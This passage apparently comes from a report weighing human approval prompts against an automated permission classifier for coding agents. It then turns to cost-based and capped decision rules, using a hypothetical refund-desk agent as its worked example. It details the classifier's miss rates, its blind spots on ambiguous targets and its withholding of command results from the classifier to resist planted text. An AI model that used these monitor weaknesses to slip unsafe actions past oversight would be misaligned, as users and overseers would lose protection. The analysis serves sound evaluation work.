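Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how many dangerous actions a developer would catch. To measure this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

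The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, or 143 of 1,053. The classifier blocked 89%, or 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed six that a tester stopped.

By those counts, a second check by a person would have added little. The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped six of them, about 5%, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. These 116 commands were also harder than average for people, who would have stopped about 16 of them at their usual rate.

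Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' failure, because they approved most of the dangerous commands even early on.

### What those catch rates would do to the refund desk

When reviewers only check proposals, the act threshold is 1 − e/(kw), where k is their catch rate. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the refund desk's agent should escalate only when it is less than about 63% sure, down from 95%. At a catch rate of 5%, the threshold is zero, because review never saves more than it costs. Even if the agent were certain to be wrong, a $5 review would prevent an expected loss of only 5% × $100, or $5.

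Setting B, the best of the tested settings when reviewers are perfect, also does badly when they are weak. It escalates 1,450 cases, 450 of which contain a wrong proposal.

| Share of wrong proposals the reviewer stops | Act threshold | Expected cost of setting B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | $12,250 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 71% | $49,600 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 63% | $51,100 |
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 0% | $55,000 |

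Never escalating costs $50,000, so setting B would cost more than having no reviewers if the catch rate were below about 16%, even with the same recall and false-positive rate as in the test.

A refund desk's reviewers might do much better than the testers, because about 31% of the cases in setting B's queue contain a mistake, while each tester saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. The closest comparison is a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and about 34% of the commands are threats. Scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players stopped 66.3% of the threats across more than 40,000 plays. If the refund desk's reviewers caught mistakes at that rate, its threshold would be 92.5% and setting B's cost would be about $27,400.

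The players had the advantage of knowing they were looking for threats, and many of them were too cautious. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the harmless commands. At the refund desk, blocking a harmless command would be like rejecting a refund the customer was owed, which costs $110.

Raising the catch rate k from 13.6% to 66.3% would save setting B about $23,700 per 10,000 cases, or $16 for each case reviewed. The firm could spend up to 27 more minutes on every review to get this improvement without losing money.

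### How much weight the comparison can bear

The comparison between the classifier and the testers comes from the company that sells the classifier. The testers also had less reason to be careful than a developer would, because the code wasn't theirs and a bad approval wouldn't have harmed them. The classifier's advantage over developers working on their own projects may therefore be smaller.

The study also measured only one of the two errors. Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands each side stopped, but not how many harmless ones the testers refused, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The version Anthropic tested in March did not block everything, since its false-block rate was 0.4%, but that test used different actions. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands the testers saw, so the 89% may rest on fewer cases than it seems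 to. If there were only 20, repeated across sessions, the classifier's 116 misses could come from two or three of them.

In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) finds it entirely believable that the classifier does better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also offers evidence from real sessions, but it is harder to interpret than the experiment. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, the auto mode figure would also be lower if the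 system flagged more harmless auto mode sessions. Users also chose their own mode. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto who turns auto mode off when he works on production systems, and if many users do the same, the manual sessions contain the riskier work.

The high approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. By August, users were approving 97% of prompts, but if only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Comparing users' responses to plans and to single actions is more informative. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of the requests to run a single action, so they do object when a decision seems worth their attention.

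Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that reviewers become less strict with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their experience, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Later reviews took longer, which doesn't fit the idea that people were simply clicking faster, although the delay may come from a growing backlog. The approval rates don't show whether the extra approvals were mistakes, and part of the rise could come from agents writing better code.

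The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Interviews can't measure a catch rate, but these make it less likely that the testers' lapses came only from working on somebody else's code.

### An independent test on ambiguous requests

The first independent measurement gave far worse rates than Anthropic's. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*) tested auto mode on requests whose purpose is clear but whose exact target isn't. They wrote 128 such requests for four kinds of operations work: deleting old code branches, cancelling cluster jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files.

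A fixed rule determined which targets each request covered. For example, a request to clean up "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered that user's jobs for that ticket, and the agent had to leave alone another job in the cluster with an almost identical name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on each request in an isolated copy of the system, and the researchers judged all 253 of its attempts to change something.

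| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that it doesn't review | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

Unreviewed file edits explain only a small part of the gap between the 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17%, because the miss rate is still 70.3% without them. Allowing edits without review makes sense for ordinary code, but the test kept its lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder, where editing a list could amount to deleting what was on it.

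Most of the gap comes from the difficulty of the cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came up in ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier also lacks the information needed to tell these targets apart, because its input includes the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands. If the agent looks up a job and finds that it belongs to someone else, the classifier doesn't receive that information. Anthropic withholds the results, accepting this loss of information, so that text planted in them can't influence the classifier. The higher share of dangerous actions in the test, 56%, doesn't explain the gap, because the miss rate is calculated only over dangerous actions.

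Ji and colleagues say their rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's and reflect a different workload, not an error in Anthropic's measurement. They tested one model as the agent, ran each request once, and used a model to judge which actions were safe. The judge agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50 sampled actions, and changing all six disputed labels would have moved the miss rate by less than 1.5 points.

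Across all these tasks, the classifier did no better than chance, blocking 19.0% of the unsafe actions and 19.8% of the safe ones. It did distinguish between them when the task was to cancel cluster jobs, blocking 47% of the unsafe actions and 10.5% of the safe ones. When the task was to restart services, it blocked one of the four unsafe actions and 13 of the 40 safe ones.

The classifier blocked a larger share of both safe and unsafe actions when the request concerned production systems. Its miss rate was 74.7%, against 88.1% for requests about less important systems, but it also blocked 34.8% of the safe actions instead of 9.2%. Ji and colleagues suggest that auto mode could ask for confirmation in such cases instead of refusing. Escalating would take some of the user's time, but the user usually knows which job is theirs and could answer in seconds.

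A firm has to judge how much of its own work resembles each test. If a quarter of its agent's dangerous actions were like those in the independent test and the rest were like Anthropic's 52, the classifier would miss about 33% of them. Naming the exact target in a request might help, but the independent test shows no clear benefit. The miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit wording, 87.8% for the vaguest, and lowest, at 72.7%, for wording in between.

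Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The recommendation is consistent with that result if developers who choose to check a few risky actions are much more attentive than those who answer routine prompts all day. The Gusto engineer works this way, checking each of the agent's calls by hand when a session touches production. Anthropic's study didn't measure this kind of selective review, so a firm that relies on it would have to measure its own catch rate.

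## When minimising average cost is the wrong rule

Choosing the setting with the lowest expected cost assumes that every error can be given a cost, that errors happen separately, that the costs include everyone's losses, and that nobody picked the costs to get a particular answer. Any of these assumptions can be false. People who favour giving every error a cost reply that the remedy is usually to correct the costs rather than change the rule.

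### Harms without a defensible price

Suppose a refund agent tells a caller where a customer's parcel was sent, and the customer had moved house to escape that caller. The firm could ask a manager how many unnecessary escalations they would accept to prevent this, but the answer would be a guess about a stranger's safety.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve economists, argue that there is no defensible rate for converting an exposed customer record into dollars, and that choosing one anyway "hides a value judgement inside a constant". They add that a firm can use its reserves to repay a financial loss but not to take back leaked data.

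Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a scheme that prices some failures and caps others. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, which they define as

value of correct work − λ × (running costs + retries + reviews + expected cost of priced failures),

where λ converts costs into the same units as the value, and equals 1 if both are in dollars. Failures with a defensible common unit, such as a refund issued in error, go into the sum. Severe failures, such as dangerous clinical advice, stay out of it. Each severe failure has a hard cap on its probability, and a system that exceeds any cap is ruled out however much value it delivers. Harms to people who did not accept the risk count as severe by default, as do harms that a firm could price only by assumption. The scheme is a proposal, and Abbas and colleagues have not tested it on a deployed system.

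Statisticians have long used a similar rule, Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits one type of error and minimises the other. It comes from hypothesis testing, where a researcher fixes the chance of a false alarm and picks the test that misses the fewest real effects. At the refund desk, the firm would cap wrongful actions and choose the setting that meets the cap with the fewest unnecessary escalations. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the usual argument for the rule: in disease screening, some consequences of a wrong result, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to price precisely. According to the review *Imbalanced classification* (2020), cost-weighting also gives no explicit guarantee that an error rate stays below a chosen level.

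Capping one error rate can leave the other very high. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) applies this rule to data from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. With one error rate capped at 25%, the other was usually well above 25%. When the classifier was allowed to leave uncertain cases undecided, it could hold both to 25%.

For the refund agent, leaving a case undecided means escalating it. The firm could cap the rates of wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals separately, then escalate as few cases as possible while staying within both caps. Rava and Gang measure each error rate only among the cases the agent decides, which keeps an agent from looking safe by deciding almost nothing. If the agent decides 200 of the 500 cases where a customer is owed money and wrongly refuses 10, its wrongful refusal rate is 5% (10 of 200), not 2%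 (10 of 500).

### The price inside a cap

People who would price everything reply that a cap implies an unstated price. Suppose the firm puts a wrongful action at $10, and an escalation still costs $5. Setting A, with 150 escalations and 400 wrongful actions per 10,000 cases, costs $4,750. Setting B, with 1,450 and 50, costs $7,750. A cap of 100 wrongful actions per 10,000 cases would rule out A, so the firm would pay $3,000 more for B. B's 1,300 extra escalations cost $6,500 and prevent 350 wrongful actions, so the cap makes sense only if preventing each one is worth at least $18.57, nearly twice the stated price.

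The last few wrongful actions cost more than this average to prevent. The cheapest way to meet the cap exactly is to use setting B on a random three quarters of cases and setting C, which has 500 escalations and 250 wrongful actions, on the rest. Moving from C to B costs $4,750 and prevents 200 wrongful actions, or $23.75 each. The cap therefore leads to the same choice as a price of $23.75 per wrongful action, which is the firm's $10 plus a hidden $13.75. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) uses the general form of this result, which is that in many cases a problem with caps is equivalent to one with prices, where each capped error carries an added cost.

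| Cap on wrongful actions per 10,000 cases | Cheapest way to meet it | Price the cap implies |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | A mix of A and C | $11.67 |
| 100 | A mix of C and B | $23.75 |
| 40 | A mix of B and reviewing everything | $855 |

Tightening the cap from 100 to 40 would multiply the implied price by 36. Caps chosen separately for different harms can also be inconsistent. If one cap implies a price of $24 and another implies $855 for a harm that is no worse, the firm could prevent more harm with the same reviewers by loosening the second cap and tightening the first.

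This is a good reason to calculate the price behind every cap, but caps and prices still respond differently when conditions change. If a busy week doubles the cost of an escalation, a firm that uses prices will escalate less and accept more wrongful actions. A firm with a cap will keep harm at the same level and pay more, and the implied price will double to $47.50. Defenders of caps want this result for a disclosure that endangers someone, because a shortage of reviewers doesn't make the disclosure less harmful.

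A cap on errors needs a stated denominator. Neyman–Pearson classification limits the share of cases needing a person that the agent wrongly acts on, so B would still meet the same cap if the base rate and its wrongful actions both doubled. Higher volume also increases the number of errors allowed by the same rate. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a limit of one irreversible event per 1,000 sessions would permit 1,000 such events in a million sessions.

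Meeting the cap in a test isn't enough either, because the true error rate can still be over the limit, as *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns. Setting B's test result of 50 wrongful actions per 10,000 cases would meet a cap of 55. But B missed 95 of the 950 test cases that needed a person, and from a sample of that size we can be 90% confident only that the true rate is no higher than about 57 per 10,000, which is over the cap.

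Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a firm should make irreversibly harmful actions impossible, as the refund tool already does by rejecting amounts above the order total. They prove that no amount of review can replace such a control, but the proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. It therefore does not settle the question for an agent that escalates before acting, because a reviewer can then block the proposal. There is still a weaker argument for the control, since a reviewer who stops most bad proposals will let some through. In their earlier simulation, where review could block the action, about 660 irreversible events per million sessions still got past it.

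### Errors that arrive together

Suppose an agent acts on a batch of 10,000 cases with an average error rate of 0.5%, and each error costs $100. The errors could be scattered, with about 50 in every batch. Or the agent could have a 0.5% chance of misreading a rule, such as the length of the refund window, and getting every case in the batch wrong. Both average 50 errors and $5,000 per batch.

| | Scattered errors | One misread rule |
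|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Loss in a typical batch | about $5,000 | $0 |
| Loss exceeded in at most 1% of batches | $6,700 | $0 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of batches | about $7,000 | $500,000 |
| Chance of losing $1 million | effectively none | 0.5% |

The third row is value at risk and the fourth is expected shortfall. Value at risk makes the misread rule look safer than scattered errors, because a disaster with a 0.5% chance falls outside the 99% of batches it covers. Nagaraj and Lee found the same problem in their simulation, where adding safeguards brought value at risk below their $2,500 limit but never brought expected shortfall below it.

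Copies of one agent can all make the same mistake on the same day, which a team of human clerks rarely does. Nagaraj and Lee simulated how much protection each agent needs against bad outcomes. A single agent needed $2,245. In a group of 256, each agent needed $153 if their errors were independent, but $782 if they shared one underlying model. The dollar figures are invented, so the fivefold gap only illustrates the effect. When they strengthened the link between agents' failures in a related test, none of their limits on individual sessions was breached. A firm that only checks cases one at a time can therefore miss this risk.

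Using models from several companies may not do much to reduce correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when their designs and suppliers differed. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language model agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. It compares the danger of correlated agents to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value.

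*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods, and warns that they could become "a single hidden bet" if they share a model. It recommends mixing models from several suppliers and adding ordinary programs that don't rely on a language model. Given the evidence on correlated errors, the ordinary programs are probably the better protection. At the refund desk, a few lines of code that compare the order date with the refund window would catch a misread window every time.

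A firm that prefers a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss is risk averse. In one common model, the value a firm places on its money is the logarithm of the amount it has, so each dollar matters more when it has fewer left. Under this model, a firm with $1.1 million would pay up to about $13,100 to remove a 0.5% chance of losing $1 million, although the average loss is only $5,000.

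People who would price everything can accept this and put the disaster in the sum at $13,100. They can also argue that 10,000 identical mistakes may cost less to fix than 10,000 different ones, because one script could correct them all. They are right that expected cost can handle correlated errors, but the firm has to price whole batches, since multiplying the error rate by $100 gives $5,000 whether or not the errors are correlated. The firm also has to decide how risk averse to be. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to adjust to different levels of risk aversion, but does not solve how to choose the level for a real deployment.

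Limits on total exposure are easier to set. If an agent has to stop after 500 refunds until someone has checked a sample, it can lose at most $50,000 to a misread rule, provided the check finds the mistake. The firm can also review a random 2% of the cases the agent handles alone. If the agent gets every case wrong, a competent reviewer will find out after 50 cases on average, and within 228 cases 99% of the time. The review costs about $1,000 per 10,000 cases and cuts the expected loss from a misread rule from $5,000 to about $25, so it pays for itself even if the firm is indifferent to risk. It won't catch the mistake if the reviewers have misread the rule too.

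*READY or Not* lets firms add a limit on expected shortfall, which it calls conditional value at risk, to a company agent's reliability target. A firm can then choose the cheapest setting that meets both.

### Losses that fall on someone else

The threshold that is cheapest for the firm can be wrong for its customers. The customer in the Air Canada chatbot case lost C$650.88, and the airline paid him C$812.02 only because he brought a claim. If one in ten such customers did so, the airline would pay an average of about C$81 per customer, an eighth of what each lost. If an escalation costs C$5, a threshold based on the airline's cost would let the agent act at 93.8% confidence, while one based on the customer's loss would require 99.2%.

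The effect is also large at the refund desk, where a wrongful refusal costs the firm $30 and has a full cost of $110. Suppose 1,000 customers have chances of being owed a refund that are spread evenly between 0 and 20%. The agent refuses customers whose chance is below 16.7% if it counts only the firm's cost, or below 4.5% if it counts the full cost, and escalates the rest.

| | Set by the firm's cost | Set by the full cost |
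|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 167 | 773 |
| Customers wrongly refused | 69 | 5 |
| Cost to the firm | $2,917 | $4,019 |
| Full cost | $8,472 | $4,432 |

The firm saves about $1,100 by setting the threshold by its own cost alone, but the full cost, which includes customers' losses, rises by about $4,000. Abbas and colleagues argue that when money only moves between two parties, only the net damage should count, since one gains what the other loses. This would lower the full cost of a wrongful refusal to $70, but the firm's preferred setting would still cost about $1,470 more overall.

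People who would put a price on every harm say the firm should use the full cost. Abbas and colleagues agree for failures that have a defensible price, and say this cost should cover everyone affected, including customers' lost time as well as refunds and fines. A regulator or court can also bring the firm's own cost closer to the full cost by making it pay. But the firm usually sets the price, and it gains by using the lower figure. Similarly, Nagaraj and Lee's model predicts that firms will invest too little in preventing failures that spread to other firms.

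Even when the average includes the full cost of errors, it doesn't show which customers bear that cost. An agent that wrongly refuses 2% of customers on average could be refusing 10% of those who write in a second language, if they make up a tenth of the caseload and everyone else is refused 1.1% of the time. Abbas and colleagues want caps on severe harms to hold within each affected group, and to be the same for low-value and high-value requests. Pricing errors by the amount at stake instead gives a customer claiming $30 less protection than one claiming $1,030, even if losing the money would hurt the first customer more. A firm could give poorer customers' losses more weight, but few firms know which customers are poor, and many customers would object to being asked.

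### Weights chosen to justify a launch

A manager who has promised to launch setting A, which needs only 15 hours of review per 10,000 cases against B's 145, can make A look best without changing the test results. The manager assumes that the firm will recover 80% of wrongly refunded money instead of 30%, cuts the repair time from 20 minutes to five, and leaves out lost customers as too uncertain. These changes reduce the estimated cost of a wrongful refund from $100 to $19. Raising the cost of each escalation from $5 to $10 to reflect busy periods then lowers the cost ratio from 20 to 1.9, where A is the cheapest setting. Each change has a plausible reason, and an approver who sees only the final ratio can't tell that they all favour A.

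Caps are just as easy to manipulate. Abbas and colleagues note that the operator has an interest in every parameter, since setting looser caps or lower losses makes more systems look acceptable. The choice of risk measure matters too, as Nagaraj and Lee found in a simulation where switching from value at risk to expected shortfall could change whether the same system passed or failed.

People who would price everything argue that this is a reason to publish the prices, because a manager who decides by instinct can be just as biased and leaves nothing to check. Abbas and colleagues likewise say of their own framework that a written calculation lets others challenge the assumptions, but that a good score doesn't show that a harm is acceptable. Publishing the prices helps only if somebody outside the launch team can object before the launch.

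Several safeguards make it harder to manipulate the numbers. Abbas and colleagues say that operators shouldn't set the weights alone, and that regulators, independent reviewers or the people who bear the risk should take part, depending on the field. At a minimum, the operator should publish each weight with its justification. Nagaraj and Lee would have the finance department set the limit on financial loss, the security chief set the limit on data exposure, and the board, lawyers or a regulator set the hard limit on irreversible events.

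The order of the steps also matters. *READY or Not* describes a procedure in which the firm first fixes its definition of success and its reliability target, then chooses a setting using one set of cases, and then tests that setting, unchanged, on fresh cases. The setting passes only if the lower end of the estimated range for its reliability is above the target. If it fails, the firm reports either that the setting did not qualify or that the evidence was insufficient. Any change to the setting requires new test cases.

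Without the last rule, a firm could keep testing settings until one passed. If it tested ten settings, each on fresh cases, and each had a true reliability exactly at the target and a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. A firm should therefore record its failed attempts as well as the setting it launched.

The procedure also reports the lowest human-review success rate at which the setting would still qualify. After launch, an auditor can check whether the firm's reviewers meet that rate, so a manager who assumed excellent reviewers to get approval would have to show that the firm has them.
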